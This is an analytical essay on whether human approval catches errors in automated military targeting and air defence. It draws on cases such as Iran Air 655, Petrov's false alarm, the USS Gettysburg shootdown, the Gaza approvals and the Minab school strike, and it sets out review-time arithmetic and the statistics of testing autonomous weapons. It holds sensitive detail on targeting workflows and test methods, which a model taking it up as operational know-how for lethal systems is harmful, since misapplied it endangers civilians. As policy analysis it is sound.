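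This case counts against the assumption that people are the safer part of a system, because the crew had correct information and replaced it with a wrong reading. They had reason to expect an attack because intelligence had warned of one that weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the ship was already in a battle. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* focused on the sailors, but the equipment also made the error easier. Crowe recommended considering a display that would show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending", and keeping vital data on the large screen so that officers did not have to look back and forth.

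Crowe doubted that the altitude report changed the outcome, since Rogers had other reasons to see a threat and almost no time to decide. Crowe was hardly a neutral judge, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he had publicly said the aircraft was diving. But his argument is plausible, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship.

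The case also does not show that an automatic system would have spared the airliner. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and a system programmed to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached within ten miles and ignored warnings would also have shot down Flight 655. If the rule had also required the aircraft to be descending, the system would have held fire, but an enemy could get around that rule by climbing.

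According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon promised to change the displays and to test Aegis operators psychologically. It disciplined nobody and put much of the blame on Iran.

### The officer who doubted the satellites

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko missile-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the Soviet military was already on alert for retaliation because it had shot down a commercial airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

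The duty officer was Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov. In the usual account, the system then reported four more launches, and Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later said that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. Ground radars detected no missiles. The standard explanation is that the satellites' sensors registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket flames.

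Scharre writes that "the world almost ended" that night, but how close it came is disputed. Petrov could report an attack but not launch a response, and Soviet leaders might have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack whatever he told them. Russian officials have since said that neither side would have launched because of a warning from a single system. Many details come from Petrov's own recollections years later, in which he put the odds that the alarm was real at about even.

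Petrov considered how a nuclear war would probably begin, which the satellites could not measure. An automated system could include a rule to distrust warnings of small attacks, but somebody would have to think of it first. The same reasoning would have misled him if the United States had really launched only five missiles.

### A cruiser fires on its own side's jets

Better technology has not removed the problem. Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

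Houthi forces had responded to US strikes sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders had reassigned strike aircraft to help shoot down drones and missiles. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the jets appeared as "unknown" aboard the Gettysburg, and observers on board thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship then misidentified the first jet as a Houthi cruise missile.

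The watch team wrongly believed that IFF and Link 16 were working. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment, but that nobody had passed this on properly. The cruiser had also cut back its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar plane overhead was having problems too. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

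When a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", an officer responsible for the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. Investigators found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him.

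The Navy later found that the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet. Since the shootdown, it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems and started 15 training initiatives. A hidden software fault can therefore affect a crew's decisions to fire, even when a person makes every one of them.

### Where the surprises came from

| Case | What was unexpected | Information that could have helped | Time to decide |
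|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A silent IFF failure, and a descent that fitted the missile criteria | The wider air picture, which the battery lacked | About 1 minute |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A false or misclassified track, and a launcher that fired once it was ready | Independent confirmation of the missile | Unclear |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | An airliner flying toward a ship in battle | The ship's own altitude data | Under 5 minutes |
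| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Sunlight that resembled rocket engines | Ground radar, and knowledge of how a war might start | Minutes |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Friendly jets returning while IFF was unreliable | The jets' crews, and other ships and aircraft | Unclear |

Most of these surprises were ordinary events, such as a transponder breaking, a flight leaving late or a jet returning to its carrier. They became dangerous in combination, as when a jet with a broken transponder descended toward a battery without its normal communications. More accurate recognition software would have helped in some cases, but the officer in Iraq would still not have known that making a launcher ready would fire it.

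People had also noticed many of the weaknesses beforehand. Encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many exercises before 2003, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. Sailors on the Gettysburg knew that their IFF kept failing. These situations were unforeseen mainly by the people who had to make the decisions that night, so part of the remedy is to tell crews about known faults in advance.

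Outside information helps only if the crew can get it and has time to use it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide but lacked the wider air picture. The Vincennes crew's own system showed the correct altitude, but they misread it in the last half-minute. On the Gettysburg, even a direct radio call did not bring a prompt order to stop. More time would therefore have helped in some cases, but only with clear displays and colleagues willing to object. Experiments can test more directly how often people accept a machine's mistakes.

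Regardless of his judgment, Petrov could doubt the alarm at less immediate risk than the other crews. As far as he knew, no missile was going to hit his post within the next minute, and ground radar could still detect a real attack if he was wrong. Rogers and the Patriot crew believed they might die if they waited. A person is more likely to be a useful safeguard when doubting the machine is not immediately dangerous.

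### A record shaped by fame and secrecy

Five cases cannot show whether people or machines make more mistakes. These became famous because a friendly aircraft or an airliner was lost, or because a nuclear war might have followed. There is usually no inquiry when an operator rejects a false alarm or an automatic system correctly holds fire. Hawley mentions reports of Patriot near misses in the 1991 Gulf War, but they are anecdotal.

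Even the 18% figure for Patriot comes from one short war with few enemy missiles and a great many friendly flights. If Patriot had engaged 900 enemy missiles instead of nine and made the same two mistakes, only about 0.2% of its targets would have been friendly. For the other cases, nobody has published a comparable count of the times a crew or a computer could have made the same mistake.

Armed forces also investigate themselves and decide what to release. The Pentagon classified the Defense Science Board's full report, and the Navy blacked out many of the Gettysburg investigation's conclusions.

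The war with Iran has not yet added a clear case. Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es in March 2026, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was probably responsible, so an automated ground defence may have played no part. In December, Abraham's *Iran war* (2026) still described the loss only as apparent friendly fire.

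## Does a human check catch the machine's mistakes?

Requiring an officer to approve every proposed attack doesn't help the officer tell which proposals are wrong. If software mistakes a bus for a launcher, a reviewer who sees only its label, score and map reference will find nothing odd, because all three fit a launcher. To catch the mistake, the reviewer needs a current picture of the road and enough time to study it. It also helps to know from training that launchers move and that this software confuses them with buses. The reviewer needs the authority to refuse, and commanders who won't punish a refusal that turns out to be wrong.

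A gap in any of these can make the others useless. An expert with an hour to review a strike on a missile launcher will still approve it if the only picture was taken before the launcher drove away. A reviewer who relies on the same file as the software tends to repeat the software's errors.

### Automation bias and fading attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a wrong label, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. A missing warning is harder to question than a wrong label, because nothing appears on the screen.

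Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias on about 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with suggestions from either a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge deferred to it too readily, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, participants' confidence in themselves, and whether the aid was described as highly competent.

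This pattern should worry an army that gives its officers a brief introduction to AI and then has them use a targeting system. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew, so their study can't show what a training course would do. The participants were also members of the public, with less training and much less at stake than military staff.

In another experiment, described in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had people play the operator of an armed drone. Participants saw a series of pictures for less than a second each, with marks that distinguished enemies from others. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant decided whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant could reconsider. The robot's advice was random, but participants reversed their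 decision in most cases where it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

Those participants had made their own judgments first, which people often recommend as a protection against automation bias. This did not protect them, probably because a glimpse of a picture gave them little reason to trust those judgments. A reviewer who has a few seconds to check a small image may be in a similar position.

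Time pressure makes automation bias worse, according to research by the engineer Mary Cummings cited in a 2026 paper on autonomous weapons by ARI, a US AI policy advocacy group. People also become less attentive during long shifts monitoring a system that seldom needs them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who approve many requests in a row stop checking them closely. The paper also cites the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails.

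Mitchell and colleagues draw mostly on civilian evidence, including programmers who supervise AI agents, and argue a position rather than report an experiment. Still, their reasoning should apply to targeting. At a fast pace, a reviewer whose software gets one proposal in ten wrong will see a mistake every few minutes. If the software improves to one mistake in a thousand, the reviewer may go a whole shift without seeing any, and approving will become a habit. They recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important points, all of which slow the work down.

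### Twenty seconds or thirty minutes

The time that review takes is easy to calculate. For 1,000 proposed targets a day, it would be:

| Time for each target | Total review time | Reviewers needed, at eight hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.4 hours | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 90 seconds | 25 hours | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 63 |

One person who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve a list of 1,000 in under six hours. Spending 30 minutes on each would take 500 hours, not counting breaks or the extra time for targets that need a specialist.

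Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong. If one reviewer catches half of them, 50 wrong attacks go ahead. A second reviewer who also catches half would cut that to 25, but only if the two reviewers' errors are independent. If both consult the same outdated record, the second may catch almost none of the remaining 50.

Reviewers also reject valid targets. If they reject 5% of the 900 correct proposals, the army loses 45 valid targets to prevent 50 wrong attacks. Most commanders would accept that trade-off if the 50 included schools and buses, but might not if they were empty sheds.

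An army could also propose fewer targets. With 200 proposals a day and the same error rate, 20 would be wrong. Thirteen reviewers could spend 30 minutes on each proposal, and if they caught 80% of the mistakes, four wrong attacks would remain instead of 50. Most of that drop would come from attacking fewer targets, and the army would have at most 180 correct targets to attack instead of 900. The share of attacks that are wrong would fall less sharply, from about 5% to about 2%.

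### The approvals reported from Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers took 20 seconds to approve a strike in Gaza, mainly checking that the target was a man. The article was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

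At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 10% were wrong, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 people. Checking the target's sex would catch the error if the target was a woman, but would miss nearly every civilian man. By this account, the main problem was what the officers checked, and spending a full minute on the same check would have caught hardly any more mistakes.

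The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It said that its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. That would be the right kind of check, but it is unclear from the rule how long officers spent on it, or from the officers' testimony how common the 20-second approvals were. Records of review times and rejected targets could settle the question, but neither side has published any.

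### The pace of strikes on Iran

The US campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, puts the number of targets in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000. Shoker and Dorsey report that the total passed 13,000 within 38 days, and that the first 100 hours brought more strikes than the first six months of the war against the Islamic State. Maven supported almost all of them, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon used the system to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

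The 38-day total averages about 340 targets a day, well below the first day's pace. Reviewing each target for thirty minutes would take about 170 hours a day, or 22 people working eight-hour days. A military the size of the American one could assign that many people. Trained reviewers may be scarce, and a surprise attack needs most of its targets at the start, but the average pace does not by itself rule out a careful check.

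### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school was less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Livingstone cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168.

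The building had once been part of the base. Between 2013 and 2016, somebody fenced it off, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink, Just Security reports. The changes were visible in commercial satellite images. But the Defense Intelligence Agency gave US Central Command data that still showed the building as part of the base. Officers there used that data to create the strike coordinates, according to officials who described the military's preliminary findings to The New York Times (2026). They reportedly did not check the data against current images, according to Just Security.

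At least one person, an analyst, had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a system not connected to the main database, according to Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation published that September. The Decoder reports the same missed note, citing the Los Angeles Times. Three sources also told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon's target-development software contained similar alerts.

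*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, is the fullest English summary of Bloomberg's investigation. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. The Pentagon had cut about 90% of the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team looked at the Minab site before the strike. Maven had cut the time staff needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes.

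None of this shows that AI chose the school, and the headline of Erfan's article overstates the findings it describes. In March, officials told the Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike, according to Gizmodo. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports the same view from its own sources. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that Maven recommended the site, but neither of the fuller summaries includes that claim.

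Bloomberg's sources describe a narrower role for AI. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, but it did not for Minab. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the strike. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence and flags errors people have missed, according to Erfan.

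The staff's expectation is an example of automation bias, in which people take the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well. It is not publicly known whether the officers who approved this target shared that expectation. CNN's account, however, describes people ignoring warnings that did appear. Both accounts could be true if they concern different staff or different software.

The error dated from years before the campaign, and officers working from paper lists could have made it too. Working more slowly would have helped only if someone had used the time to check sources outside the database. A second reviewer reading the same entry would have approved the same building, but one recent satellite image could have exposed the mistake.

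Speed still matters, because an army that attacks more targets acts on more of its old errors. If one entry in 1,000 had a fault like this one, a list of 13,000 targets would contain 13 faulty entries. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow a question, because AI can amplify failures that an organisation already has.

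Outsiders cannot yet test these explanations against the full record. By July, leaders had not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). By 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, EconoTimes reports.

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told a House subcommittee in May that Maven amplifies human judgment and is often more accurate than an analyst working alone (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Even if that is true of finding vehicles in images, it may not help when a building's record is wrong. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation of early US experiments with AI targeting in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose when the military introduced the technology, and found no evidence that AI reduced it. The timing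 alone doesn't show that AI caused the rise, since the number and kind of strikes could also have changed.

### A platoon leader's mistake

Human judgment can fail even when the person has good information. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) describes his own mistake. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

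Ramos thinks that software combining the sensor data and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he argues that a machine should only inform such a decision, never make it. He writes that a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and that soldiers judge which from behaviour and context. He thinks more data and computing power will not give AI that ability.

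His story supports the first half of this argument better than the second. All his sources agreed, and another person given the same reports would probably have approved the shot. The story shows why a commander might want a machine that checks for contradictions. It cannot show that a machine deciding alone would have done worse, and one firefight is not enough evidence for a claim about what AI can never do.

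Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean, high altitudes and structured airspace. That exception may be too generous, because the Patriot and Vincennes crews shot down friendly and civilian aircraft. But his account does show that an error rate leaves out who is responsible. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, so his superiors knew whom to question.

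### Drop the check or restore it?

People can draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. One is that an army might as well let the software attack by itself if a 20-second approval catches almost nothing. If hurried reviewers catch only five of 100 mistakes, removing them would raise wrong attacks from 95 to 100 and save nearly six hours of work. That reasoning is sound for a ship with seven seconds to defend itself.

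The argument for removing a poor human check is much weaker when the targets are buildings, which cannot move. Five wrong attacks a day may kill a great many people. Even a poor check also limits the pace of strikes and keeps someone in a position to halt the next ones when news arrives that one has hit a school. Most importantly, the argument is based on the value of a bad check, and an army can choose to have a better one. Evidence that people approve strikes too quickly does not show that the software is accurate enough to use without their approval.

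The alternative is to restore the human check, and several people in Washington want Congress to require it. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics centre and an institute for governance, and none speaking for the Pentagon. Oliverio reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. That criticism applies to a law that requires only approval as much as to current practice.

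A bill from July 2026, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, goes somewhat further. Besides human oversight of lethal force, it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This only partly addresses the need for independent information. In Minab, reviewers needed a recent source more than a non-AI one. The Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated record might have met the bill's requirement, and it would have confirmed the school there as a military site.

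ARI proposes instead that Congress require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement. In ARI's reading of the research, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that picture improves little after about seven. However, one of the two studies it cites tested how quickly drivers grasp the traffic around an automated car, which takes less time than checking whether a building is still a barracks.

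Five seconds is also a quarter of the review time that critics found alarming in Gaza. At five seconds each, one reviewer could approve 1,000 targets in about 83 minutes. ARI calls the window a conservative minimum and acknowledges that operators would also need training, better displays and commanders who expect them to question the software. Its own evidence suggests that these matter more than the length of the window. ARI says that the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, but the British inquiry found that they had about a minute.

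The proposal exempts defensive systems that must respond without delay, so the ship could still fire automatically. Commanders could waive the five-second decision window for other missions if they notified Congress. No one can use that window when a drone has lost its radio link, so a commander would need a waiver before letting the drone search for targets by itself.

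## What can testing show about situations nobody thought to test?

Before letting a drone search for targets by itself, a commander would want to know how often it attacks the wrong thing. Testers can measure this only for conditions like those they have tried. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that without an operator to adjust to other conditions, responsibility for safety shifts to the people who designed, built and tested the weapon.

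### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a drone completes *n* trials without a wrong attack. It may be nearly perfect, or it may have been lucky. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through them all was (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the failure rate at which the drone would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

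(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A higher failure rate would make a record with no failures even less likely, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

| Trials without a wrong attack | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
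| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

At 20 flights a day, 30,000 trials would take more than four years. One wrong attack would raise the number needed to about 47,000. Good weapons can also miss this standard. A drone that fails once in 10,000 attacks has a 95% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. To have an even chance of no failures, it would have to fail only about once in 43,000 attacks.

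An army could accept less evidence, but 300 trials without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of up to 1%. In a campaign against 13,000 targets, roughly the number US forces struck in Iran in 38 days, a 1% failure rate would mean 130 wrong attacks, while a rate of one in 10,000 would mean one or two.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If recognition software correctly identifies a parked launcher on Monday, it will probably identify the same launcher in the same light on Tuesday, so a thousand such flights may provide little more evidence than one. The Department of Defense warns that repeating a test under identical conditions shows how much a system's behaviour varies, but not how it performs under other conditions.

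A larger problem is that the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose that a share *q* of real missions is unlike anything the testers tried. The trials provide no information about those missions, so the drone might fail in all of them. The highest failure rate that the evidence allows across all missions is then:

(1 − *q*) × 3/*n* + *q*

If *q* is 1%, then 30,000 clean trials give 0.99 × 0.01% + 1%, or about 1.01%, which is a hundred times the rate the testers set out to show. A million clean trials would lower the result only to 1.0003%, because no number of trials in familiar conditions can bring it below *q*.

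This is the worst case, and a well-designed drone may cope with most of the strange missions. But even if it never failed in familiar conditions, it would have to attack wrongly in no more than 1% of the strange missions to keep its overall failure rate within one in 10,000. Nobody has measured how often it would attack wrongly in strange missions, and nobody knows *q* before a war. Once a drone has completed a few thousand trials without a failure, its testers would therefore usually learn more by flying it somewhere new than by repeating the same tests.

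### Ten conditions, nearly ten million combinations

Weather alone can produce too many combinations of conditions to test them all. The Department of Defense lists ten weather-related conditions that can affect an autonomous system: temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, precipitation, light, wind, currents, the angle of the sun and visibility. With only five settings for each, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing one a minute would take more than 18 years.

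Terrain, traffic, friendly forces and enemy tactics multiply the total further. Having 18 conditions instead of ten would produce 3.8 trillion combinations. The guidebook estimates that the total could easily be in the billions to trillions.

Testers can shrink the problem by covering every pair of settings instead of every full combination. Suppose a drone may fly by day or night, over clear ground or snow, with its radio link working or jammed. There are eight combinations, but four tests include every possible pair:

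| Test | Light | Ground | Radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Working |
| 2 | Day | Snow | Jammed |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Jammed |
| 4 | Night | Snow | Working |

If the drone fails whenever it flies over snow without a link, test 2 will reveal it. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with five settings each contain 1,125 pairs of settings, and 50 well-chosen tests can cover them all.

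But none of the four tests in the table combines night, snow and jamming. If the drone fails only when all three coincide, it will pass all four tests. The 50 tests have the same weakness. Ten conditions with five settings each allow 15,000 combinations of three settings, and 50 tests can cover at most 6,000 of them, so at least 60% go untried. At least three conditions coincided when the Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado.

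Covering each pair once or twice also gives little information about failures that happen only some of the time. If night and snow together cause a wrong attack in one flight out of ten, a single flight at night over snow will miss the problem nine times out of ten. However the tests are arranged, they cannot include a condition that is missing from the list.

### Searching by computer

Testers need to examine many situations and to test realistically, but the Department of Defense acknowledges that they have to trade one against the other. Methods that can examine huge numbers of situations do so by simplifying the world, while the most realistic tests are too slow and expensive to repeat many times.

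Simulation is one of the faster ways to test. The drone's software flies a virtual drone over a virtual battlefield, often much faster than real time. According to the guidebook, testers could examine trillions of scenarios this way. Ten thousand computers running at 1,000 times normal speed could finish a trillion one-minute scenarios in about ten weeks. But some autonomy software works properly only at normal speed, and the same job would then take about 190 years.

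Programmers have to describe everything in a simulated world, including how snow looks to the drone's camera and how a launcher reflects radar. A model may handle simulated snow well and still fail in real snow. Engineers call such differences between simulation and reality the "reality gap". A simulator can contain only conditions that somebody knew how to describe. The guidebook is therefore more realistic where it acknowledges that complete testing before deployment is often impossible than where it promotes simulation as a way to address "all operational conditions and edge cases".

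The Department of Defense recommends alternating between simulated and real tests. Testers first run large batches of simulations to find the conditions in which the software begins to perform poorly. They then use their few live flights to test those conditions, because they learn little from flights that are certain to succeed or fail. If the live results differ from the simulated ones, they correct the simulator and run the batches again.

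This is an efficient way to use live flights, but it can hide the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the simulator makes wet snow look too much like dry snow, and the simulated drone handles both easily. The testers would have no reason to fly the real drone in wet snow, where it fails. Using some live flights to test conditions that look safe in simulation would give them a chance of finding the failure.

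Automatic domain randomisation makes simulated tests more varied by drawing thousands of random combinations of such things as lighting, terrain, object size and sensor noise, within ranges that testers set. It might combine a low sun, a wet road and a noisy camera, which no tester had thought of putting together. But it finds rare problems slowly, because testers need about three million draws for a 95% chance of hitting a combination that comes up once in a million. The program also varies only what testers choose, so if its library of objects contains no buses, it will never put one beside the road.

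Other programs search more selectively for places where a small change in conditions causes a large change in behaviour. For example, a drone may recognise a launcher with no snow on it but not one covered completely. The program tries 50% cover, then 25% or 75% depending on the result, and keeps halving the gap. Seven tries locate the point of failure to within one percentage point, while checking every point in turn would take about 100. Testers can then fly real missions in conditions near that point. The method still depends on an accurate simulator, and it can miss a narrow range of failures, for example if the drone also fails between 30% and 32% cover but works on either side.

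### Asking people what could go wrong

In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy and tries to make the drone fail, using jamming, decoys or other tricks. Because the team can watch how the drone reacts and adjust its next move, this method is better than testing randomly drawn scenarios at finding weaknesses that an enemy would exploit. For example, if the team discovers that the drone will attack any strong transmitter, the team could put one on a hospital roof.

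The method depends on how accurately the team imagines the enemy, and the Department of Defense warns that the team may be wrong. Opposing soldiers also have their lives at stake and can study the drone for the whole war, while a test team may get a few weeks with it.

Failure path testing checks whether software recovers or stops in a controlled way after something breaks. Testers feed the software invalid data, cut its network connection or overload its computer. This suits the familiar problem of a lost radio link, but even here the possible sequences of events soon become too numerous to map.

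People can also look for surprises without running the system at all. System-theoretic process analysis, a type of hazard analysis, begins with the losses that a team wants to prevent. The team then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and examines every command in it. A command can be dangerous in four ways:

- nobody gives it when it is needed
- somebody gives it when it should not happen
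- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it lasts too long or stops too soon

The team then works out what could lead to each of these. The method should catch commands like the Patriot order "Bring your launchers to ready." Anyone who asked what the order would do in each operating mode would have found that in automatic mode it could fire a missile. That is easy to see in hindsight, but a team could have found the danger without flying an aircraft or knowing about the radar interference.

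The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas in which a team used this analysis on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory safety and airworthiness processes, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. For instance, some instructions for handing control between the human and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might have been dangerous.

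Fifty extra issues are good evidence that ordinary reviews miss things, but they do not show how many issues the team also missed. Results vary with the team's skill, and the analysis does not by itself estimate how likely or serious each problem is. The analysis is probably best at finding bad interactions between people, rules and machines. A team could list "the software mistakes a bus for a launcher" as a hazard, but it would still need images to find out when that happens.

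### Turning test results into permission

Somebody eventually has to decide whether all this evidence is enough. An assurance case sets out the argument for that decision. It starts with a claim, such as "this drone will not attack civilian vehicles", and splits it into smaller claims that can be supported with evidence. For example, test results might support the claim that the software distinguishes buses from launchers. The assurance case also lists challenges to each claim, called defeaters, with a response to each.

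Writing out the argument can expose a gap that would be hard to spot in a pile of test reports. For example, if every image of a bus was taken in summer, a reviewer can ask about winter. But somebody has to think of a defeater, a reason the argument might be wrong, before anyone can answer it. The Department of Defense also acknowledges that it is hard to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves. A long, well-organised case may seem more convincing than its evidence justifies. The department would accept weaker evidence for a system with runtime assurance, a verified monitor that overrides the main software at a safety limit.

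Another option is task-based certification, which approves the drone for one task at a time, much as pilots qualify for different aircraft. The drone might be approved to attack radar sites in open desert but not trucks near towns. This does little to discover surprises, but it should reduce how many the drone meets. If the restriction cut *q* from 1% to 0.1%, the highest overall failure rate consistent with 30,000 clean trials would fall from 1.01% to 0.11%.

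That benefit lasts only while units respect the limits, and in war they have good reasons to stretch them. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Crews worked out how to use it against moving vehicles when they needed to, and they could watch the results and adjust their technique. If a commander sends a drone certified for the desert into a town, the drone may have no comparable way to detect that its task has changed.

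### What self-driving cars revealed on real roads

Armed forces publish little about how their AI systems fail, so Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, turned to cars. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, used crash reports that US regulators require from companies running self-driving cars on public roads. She sorted the California crashes of 2023 into four types and noted which ones developers had anticipated:

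| Type of crash | Share of crashes | Anticipated in design? |
|---|---|---|
| The car possibly detected something that was not there | 50% | No |
| Another road user did something unexpected | 33% | No |
| The car missed an object | 10% | Yes |
| The car saw the scene correctly but planned badly | 7% | Yes |

In the most common type of crash, the car braked hard for no visible reason and the driver behind ran into it. Cummings writes that nobody knows what causes these false detections, though there is some evidence that shadows play a part. The problem emerged only once the cars were on real roads. She concludes that an army that tests AI weapons only in simulation may never discover their hidden failures.

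The figures are not quite as bad for designers as they look, because they are shares of crashes and do not show how often the cars crashed. If designers had prevented most of the failures they anticipated, most of the remaining crashes would come from failures they had not anticipated. Some of the rear-end collisions may also have had nothing to do with false detections, since about 30% of crashes between human drivers are rear-end collisions. Even so, most of the crashes that still occurred came from problems that years of development had not revealed.

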